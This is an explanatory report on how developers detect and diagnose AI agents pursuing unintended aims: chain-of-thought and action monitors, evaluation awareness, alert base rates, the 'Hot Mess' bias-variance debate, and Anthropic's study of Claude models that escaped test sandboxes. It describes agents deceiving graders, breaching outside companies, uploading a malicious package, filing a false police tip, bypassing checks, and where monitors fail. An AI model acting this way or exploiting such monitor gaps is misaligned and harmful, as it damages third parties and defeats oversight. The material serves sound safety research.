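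These figures measure ability, since the researchers asked for the escape. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that monitoring actions works better when an agent has to do more to cause harm.

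### Written reasoning

An agent's actions rarely show why it took them, but its chain of thought sometimes does. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in theirs about trying to deceive the grader. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, the company used such monitoring mainly for internal coding work and not for research runs like these.

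That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened. Also, a page helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who responded on June 27 had already found the message board.

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own monitors, using the three incidents that it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block an action before it happens | Caught the behaviour reliably |
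| Cybersecurity classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the chain of thought | Missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The offline monitors missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that it was doing no real harm.

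Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September, after further experiments on the transcripts, they concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. They wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it said. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports similar evidence that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

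Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. If training penalizes a model for admitting in its reasoning that it took a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Developers who count only the admissions cannot tell which happened.

Anthropic tries not to train on the chain of thought, because doing so could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It found that several misconfigurations had nevertheless caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought, and it has since added technical safeguards.

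Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

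An agent's written reasoning is better at revealing an unintended aim than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it is trying to fool its grader and then does so, it was probably not confused. If it gives an innocent reason, that reason may be true, but it may also be incomplete or biased.

### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They may contain information that never appears in the model's output, such as signs of more uncertainty about a claim than the text expresses.

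In assessing its incidents, Anthropic found weak evidence from activations that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. At present, such evidence can help investigators judge whether a model believed its own explanation, but it isn't enough alone. An interpretation of activations can be wrong, and investigators have no independent account of the model's beliefs to compare it with. They can test the interpretation by checking whether it predicts what the model does next, or whether changing the activations changes the behaviour, as in the steering experiments on emergent misalignment.

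This kind of evidence is also hard for outsiders to get, because it requires running the model with access to its internal activity. The outside investigators of OpenAI's incident, for example, did not have this access to the main model involved.

### Tests before release

Monitoring can detect problems in what an agent is doing or has already done. Pre-release tests are meant to find them earlier, but they can find only what their designers thought to look for. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as the company later found in Mythos 5. The company had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended scope. It has since added such a test.

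A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic tested the model in invented situations that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said that it might be in a test. Anthropic expected that the model also suspected this when it did not say so, and decided not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

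In some tests, models now very often suspect that they are being evaluated. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The test measures

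r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in half of the rest. The measured rate of misbehavior is then 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs whether or not it suspects a test would get the same result, though it would be far safer in real use.

Researchers can try to tell these models apart by comparing runs in which the model shows signs of suspecting a test with runs in which it doesn't. But if it shows suspicion in 96% of runs, only about eight of 200 runs would be without it, and in some of those the model might have suspected a test without writing so. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, since details that make a situation seem artificial may affect behaviour for other reasons. Suspecting a test isn't in itself a sign of a wrong aim, and in all these cases the model was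 right that it was being tested.

### Traces outside the developer's systems

An agent that acts on the internet leaves traces on other people's computers, where they can find them even if the developer overlooks its own logs. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems and announced it before OpenAI's alert of July 19. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its own incidents. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

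Victims can usually see the damage but not who or what caused it. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records that the intrusion was an attempt to pass a test. If there is no damage, outsiders may notice nothing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several such cases, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

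On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the page gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

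The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it in October. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

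The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip all along, but neither noticed it. On the police website, it looked like any other worthless message. In Anthropic's records, it was one form submission in an automated test, and nobody had told the model not to submit forms. Even now that the event is known, it is hard to classify. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, but here no restriction blocked it. The agent had to make up a task and complete it, and it may simply have done so with very poor judgement, which would be ordinary inefficiency. Checking what it did with many other forms would help to show whether it tends to invent facts whenever that lets it finish.

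### Finding a few cases among millions

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, ten of which contain a real case, and a monitor that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. The monitor will produce about nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones.

If b is the share of transcripts with a real case, s the monitor's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is genuine is

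P(real | alert) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

In this example, about 0.9% of alerts are genuine. One person spending 15 minutes on each alert would need more than six working weeks to review them all. A monitor with perfect sensitivity would add only one true alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 100 false alerts and making one alert in 12 genuine.

These numbers also help to explain failures of interpretation, because a reviewer who dismissed every alert in the example without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. This may be why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

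Developers can reduce the number of alerts they need to review by passing them through a second monitor. If that monitor also detects 90% of real cases and wrongly passes on 1% of the false alerts, about eight true alerts and ten false ones remain. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true, they would miss the same incident, so it makes sense to combine a monitor that reads reasoning with one that checks actions or network records.

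They can also search first where real cases are likely. If all ten cases in the example came from 10,000 runs on tasks that agents could not solve, a search of those runs would produce nine true alerts and only about ten false ones. The OpenAI agents' message board was mostly about such tasks, so this kind of search might have worked well there, but it would miss anything that happened in other runs.

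Finding incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are searched, as Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent that helped with the search had overlooked another set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered this set, which contained a fourth incident, while gathering material for METR.

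It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search again found the four known incidents, which consisted of seven runs in total, and found no others as severe.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few or no other incidents of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about deviation in general, because the initial scan would miss an agent that pursued an unintended aim without any sign of internet access. Persuasive reasoning in a transcript could also have misled Claude as a reviewer, although Claude did recognize the Mythos 5 incident.

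Before the incidents, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Three of the four incidents consisted of a single run, which a one-in-ten sample would have had only a 10% chance of including. Anthropic now has a live monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI also introduced real-time monitoring after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

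At the rates in the example, false alarms would cause live blocking to end about 1,000 harmless runs in a million. A testing team can repeat those runs, but the interruptions would be more disruptive for a company whose agents serve customers or manage equipment. That company would have more reason to raise the threshold for an alert and accept a greater chance of missing a real case.

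## Random error and consistent pursuit of a wrong aim

A single failure rarely shows whether an agent made a random error or was pursuing a wrong aim. If the developer gives the agent the same task many times, a pattern may appear. Statisticians describe such patterns by dividing error into bias, the part that is the same in every attempt, and variance, the part that differs between attempts.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

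Suppose an attempt at a task scores y = 1 if it passes and y = 0 if it fails, and ȳ is the average score over many attempts. Then

average of (1 − y)² = (1 − ȳ)² + average of (y − ȳ)²

The left-hand side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts, so it equals the variance divided by the total error, each summed over all tasks.

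Two agents could each fail 10% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. Agent A always fails the same ten tasks and always passes the rest, while agent B fails each task one time in ten.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 90% |
| Failures if a majority of three attempts decides | 10% | 2.8% |

Agent B averages 0.9 on every task, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the other 0.09 of its error is variance. If the three attempts in the last row are independent, repeating the work removes most of agent B's failures and none of agent A's, which is why separating bias from variance matters in practice.

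On a single test that an agent fails with probability p, the total error is p and the squared bias is p², so incoherence is 1 − p. Any rare failure therefore counts almost entirely as variance, however purposeful the agent is when it fails. In the simulated AI laboratory described earlier, Kimi K2.6 covertly interfered with an experiment in one run out of 20. If we count covert interference as the error, its incoherence was 95%, but this reflects only how rare the interference was, and Kimi could still have planned it carefully.

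### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask whether AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The main models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at most questions. For the programming tasks, they scored each automated test as in the example above. For multiple choice, they mainly used a version of the division based on the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. A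 version based on squared error gave similar results.

Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where the researchers could measure it. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The same happened on SWE-bench with attempts that took more actions.

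Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the extra reasoning let the models correct mistakes. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world can seldom use this remedy, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

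The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell much faster than their random error (variance).

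A third piece of evidence is a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group judged more intelligent. Because the survey reflects the judgments of only eleven people, it is evidence about how people use the two words rather than about how machines fail.

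Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

That conclusion leaves out a large class of wrong aims, those that training itself rewards. The researchers divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what training rewards, and the gap between what training rewards and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, where the target was a correct answer or working code. But the researchers expect it to dominate the errors of very capable models when developers reward the wrong thing, so they think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. The cheating that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their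 own training runs belongs to this class, so it doesn't contradict the study.

### Criticisms and replies

The fullest criticism came from RobertM on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected first to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests a muddled agent but here means only the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. In the comments, a member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

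According to the same comment, the study did not measure whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. This matters for loss of control because an agent that pursues a different wrong aim in each of 20 runs could do serious harm in any of them, yet its errors would count as largely random under the study's measure.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, answered RobertM point by point. He apologised for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post and revised it, but he defended the paper. He argued that it would be much better if a model's errors were nearly all variance, because any unintended goal would not stay the same across copies of the model or over time. His conclusion follows for copies of the model, but for a single long run it also needs the evidence about errors within an attempt.

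They also disagreed about the effect of model size. RobertM thought the paper emphasised the exceptions, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of its experiments. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments. He said he had drawn only the weaker conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, and this is the conclusion the data support.

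RobertM's remaining objections concern what the results imply for much more capable systems. One is that the paper assumes away schemers. According to Sohl-Dickstein, a schemer would show up as bias, because it consistently reaches an outcome that its developers do not want. But the bias would appear only in tests where the schemer acted on its goal. If it answered every test question correctly, there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

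Another dispute resembles the one over counting arguments, with the sides reversed. The paper points out that systems that act as optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of their general kind. RobertM quoted a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which said that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and training finds those anyway. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. They do work hard to reduce errors, but he sees no comparable pressure on whether the remaining errors are bias or variance.

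The "Hot Mess" paper presents its finding about reasoning length as its most robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that the questions may produce it. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can justify several. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the explanation applies within each question. It is less obvious how the explanation would apply to the programming tasks.

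*The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence does not distinguish between three causes of failure. An agent may lose track of an important fact it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for a fact that one question would have revealed. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly. The essay predicts that the first cause explains most of the incoherence in long runs, and proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten fact just before the agent decides. Its author had not yet run that test.

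### Why consistent error does not prove an aim

Agent A in the example has no variance, yet nothing suggests that it wants anything. Its ten bad tasks may all involve converting between time zones, which it has never learned to do. A fixed gap in ability, like a bug, produces the same failure every time. RobertM objected to the experiment with small networks on these grounds, arguing that the smallest ones had a large bias because they could not follow the path, and that it would be odd to call them misaligned.

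Bias can even come from the test. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. If a key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will appear consistently wrong.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hides whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. A model that never answers a certain question correctly might always choose the wrong answer B, or it might choose at random among the wrong answers B, C and D. Scored as pass or fail, both patterns are pure bias, with an incoherence of 0%. If we instead treat each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, the squared error is 2 in both cases. The model that always chooses B still has no variance, but the one that chooses at random has a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3, so its incoherence is 33%. A finding that an agent "fails consistently" may therefore mean only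 that it fails every time, not that it makes the same error each time.

A series of errors suggests an aim when the errors lead to the same substitute outcome by different routes. Suppose agent A's ten bad tasks have nothing in common except that their tests contradict the instructions, and each attempt ends with the tests disabled. In one attempt the agent deletes them, in another it marks them as optional, and in a third it changes the values they check against. An inability to convert time zones would not explain why such different actions keep producing the same result. Goal misgeneralization can look like this too, as it did in the CoinRun agent.

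To suggest a wrong aim, the substitute outcome also has to be one that mistakes would seldom produce. Many different errors can crash a program, so a hundred crashes with a hundred causes don't suggest that the agent was aiming at a crash. Very few errors would give a faulty program a perfect test result by chance, so repeated results of that kind are stronger evidence that the agent was aiming at them.

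How consistently a system seems to pursue a goal also depends on the range of situations in which it is observed. A reader pointed out in a comment on Sohl-Dickstein's earlier essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that a thermostat seems to pursue a temperature very consistently, but only in the narrow circumstances it was built for. If someone holds a match under its sensor, it will leave the heat off even as the house freezes. An agent observed only on tasks like those in its training may seem purposeful for the same reason.

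### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) tries to measure directly how far a system's behaviour is organised around a goal, by testing how well the goal predicts what the system does. The candidate goal is written as a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Each prediction comes from a policy that achieves a certain average value and is otherwise as random as possible, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it pursues that goal. The score is the accuracy of the best such prediction.

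For one choice among n options, with every option equally likely as the baseline, we can write the score in bits as

score = log₂ n + Σₐ π(a) · log₂ q(a)

Here π(a) is how often the agent chooses option a, and q(a) is how often it would choose a according to the goal-based prediction. Suppose an agent leaves a room by one of four doors. It takes the red door 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The goal "leave by the red door" scores 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. If its designers wanted it to use one of the other doors, their intended goal scores only 0.21 bits, because knowing that the agent usually avoids that door does little to help predict which one it will take. An agent that chose at random would score zero for any goal. An investigator can thus use the scores to compare an intended goal with a substitute, but only if someone has thought of the substitute.

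This score depends only on behaviour, so a clumsy agent with a firm goal and a skilful agent with a weak one may get the same result. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate willingness from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities and resources for a goal it has been given. They first test the model on the separate parts of a task and predict how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Then they compare this prediction with its actual performance.

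Suppose two agents each find the cheapest of 20 suppliers in 54% of attempts. Separate tests show that the first agent reads and compares prices well enough to succeed 90% of the time, but it tends to stop after checking a few suppliers. The second often misreads prices and could succeed only 55% of the time at best. In a simplified version of the measure, the first agent scores 54/90, or 60%, because it leaves much of its ability unused, while the second scores 54/55, or 98%.

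Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. A low score for goal-directedness doesn't mean a model was pursuing a different goal, since it may have learned to stop early. The method also relies on the model doing its best in separate tests of its ability. If a model held back in those tests too, its poor performance would be mistaken for a lack of ability.

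A third approach adds evidence from inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* begins with ordinary capability tests, because consistent failure may reflect limited ability, and then changes the agent's surroundings. It also uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's activations, to estimate where the agent "believes" things are and what steps it plans to take. If an agent moves away from its goal but towards the place where the probes indicate it "believes" the goal is, it is mistaken about the goal's location, and there is no need to assume that it has a wrong aim.

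### Accidents and wrong aims

The dispute over the Hot Mess study is part of a wider one about how to understand the incidents of 2026. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. On this view, failures call for the kind of engineering that made other technologies dependable. They have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Agents A and B, which are equally accurate but fail very differently, show why both measurements might be useful.

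After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) called such incidents "primarily a security story" in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, and that further money spent on control will probably do more good than the same money spent on alignment. They don't regard the problem as solved, because they think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. They also say that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

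AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become. An agent's aims matter less if operators can always restrict it to what its task requires, but if future agents can get around such restrictions, their aims determine what happens next.

An event can also be an accident for a company even when the agents involved acted purposefully. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term for accidents that complex systems can be expected to produce, but it describes agents that coordinated through message boards. Their efforts to get past a scorer fit the pattern of different routes to the same outcome, which distinguishes their conduct from random error.

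Others accept that AI systems may be incoherent but deny that this is reassuring. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that humans often sabotage themselves yet still decide the fate of gorillas. In the discussion of RobertM's post, another commenter argues that a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one if the gap in intelligence were large enough. The harm also does not require hostility. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, thinks that AI systems that hack on their own, without malice, may be more destabilising than people who hack with AI.

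Random variation can make a group of agents more dangerous. Suppose each of 300 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way into a protected system. By the measure used in the Hot Mess study, each agent's break-ins are 99% incoherent. But the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and if the agents share what they find, all of them can then use it. Random errors accumulate in such a group because it passes on whatever worked instead of averaging many answers, which would cancel them.

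## Experiments that separate a wrong aim from confusion

Running an agent many times can show that its failures form a pattern, but different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, a coding agent that deletes the code that monitors it may be trying to escape oversight. It may also wrongly believe that the code is no longer used, have taken an order to speed up the program as permission to delete the monitoring code, or not have checked what the code was for. An investigator can test these explanations by changing one condition, running the agent again, and seeing whether it still deletes the code.

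| Explanation | Change that should make the deletion much rarer |
|---|---|
| A wrong aim | Add a second monitor that the agent can't remove, so that it gains nothing by deleting the first |
| A false belief | Show the agent that the code is in use |
| An unclear instruction | State which files the agent may delete |
| Carelessness | Make the agent look up what a file does before deleting it |

These tests are imperfect. For example, an agent that aims to reduce oversight might still obey a direct order to leave the code alone, so its obedience wouldn't prove that the original order was the problem.

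The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the AI system knew the act violated the user's intent but did it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm. In the essay's worked example, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save a file. The check blocked the file because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

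The model did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised leaving the errors in someone else's project, as it sometimes should have if it thought they should stay. The researchers also let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. If it had something to hide, it might have chosen a narrower review after cheating, but it didn't. It might have suspected a test, or not have understood the choice. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy, but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove.

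Changing a single condition can miss causes that work together. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Company files showed that the main client used the product to surveil ethnic minorities. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced this material with mundane content. Disclosure fell to 35% when they removed only the ethical concerns, and to about 3% only when they removed several concerns together. The model disclosed the problem much more often to the company's board (88%) than to a reporter (29%) or landlords (11%), so ethics alone can't explain its behaviour. The reasons it gave most often were not the ones with the largest measured effect.

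### Four incidents and a changing diagnosis

Anthropic used similar methods in its September 2026 assessment of the four incidents in which misconfigured cybersecurity tests had left Claude models connected to the internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret string.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that inspect new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
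- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into an unrelated party's system. It stopped when it recognized a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the string on its fictional target. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records and changed some of them. This happened in four separate runs.
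- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into a third party's machine.

In July, Anthropic viewed the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, it attributed them to a failure of operational security together with motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment named two forms of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify the model's actions. Recklessness means continuing to pursue a task even when this could lead to harm.

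The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem mainly to the companies' testing arrangements, because one outside partner had built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but the lack of isolation doesn't explain why the models carried on when they had evidence that the systems were real. Missing that evidence would be an error, but a model that noticed it and carried on would also have a fault in its policy.

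### What Mythos 5 wrote and how it answered questions

Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated, but at one point it noticed that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as part of the exercise.

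To test whether the evidence supported this belief, Anthropic showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it ignored the question of whether the evidence was real.

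Some of this difference may not be bias. The copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the original model during the run. The original model had also read that it had no internet access, which was a reason to expect a simulation. But that statement hardly justified reading nearly every later sign the same way, and the model never tested its conclusion systematically.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the model's history for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record affected the model's answers.

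The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These answers contradicted one another, so they can't all be honest reports of a single belief. But small changes in wording also changed the answers, and a model may be unable to report accurately why it acted.

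### What its activations suggest

Anthropic used two tools to get its weak evidence from the model's activations. The first, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. It found signals for words such as "probably" slightly more often where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

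Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but the autoencoder can invent details. Its output can also merely describe the text the model is writing. For example, its output described the model as "building a justification for continuing" while the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much tools that read a model's activations help to explain its behaviour. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change what a model did, which they could check by running the changed prompt. Agents given one of three such tools did no better than agents that read only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might help more with deception. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims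 based on these tools as only suggestive.

### What happened when Anthropic changed the evidence

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after changing one piece of evidence. This lets investigators measure what the model does without trusting its explanation.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. With the original evidence, the model wrote in about 11% of reruns that the system might be real, and it acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model wrote in 88% of reruns that it might be real, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. In one rerun, it wrote that this looked like the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

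A line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an imitation had a much larger effect. After reading that line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) shows why a low rate of harm needs this kind of breakdown. Some of the harmless responses may be refusals, while others may not resolve the conflict at all.

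An ordinary false belief explains these results poorly, because a model that was simply mistaken should have acted differently once it thought the system might be real. Complete indifference to real harm doesn't fit either, because the unambiguous statement stopped the original plan. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty to stop but very little evidence to continue. This supports Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether the model privately believed its surroundings were real.

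Anthropic then inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the instruction. It found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. In the experiments on goal drift, models also tended to continue what their record showed them doing.

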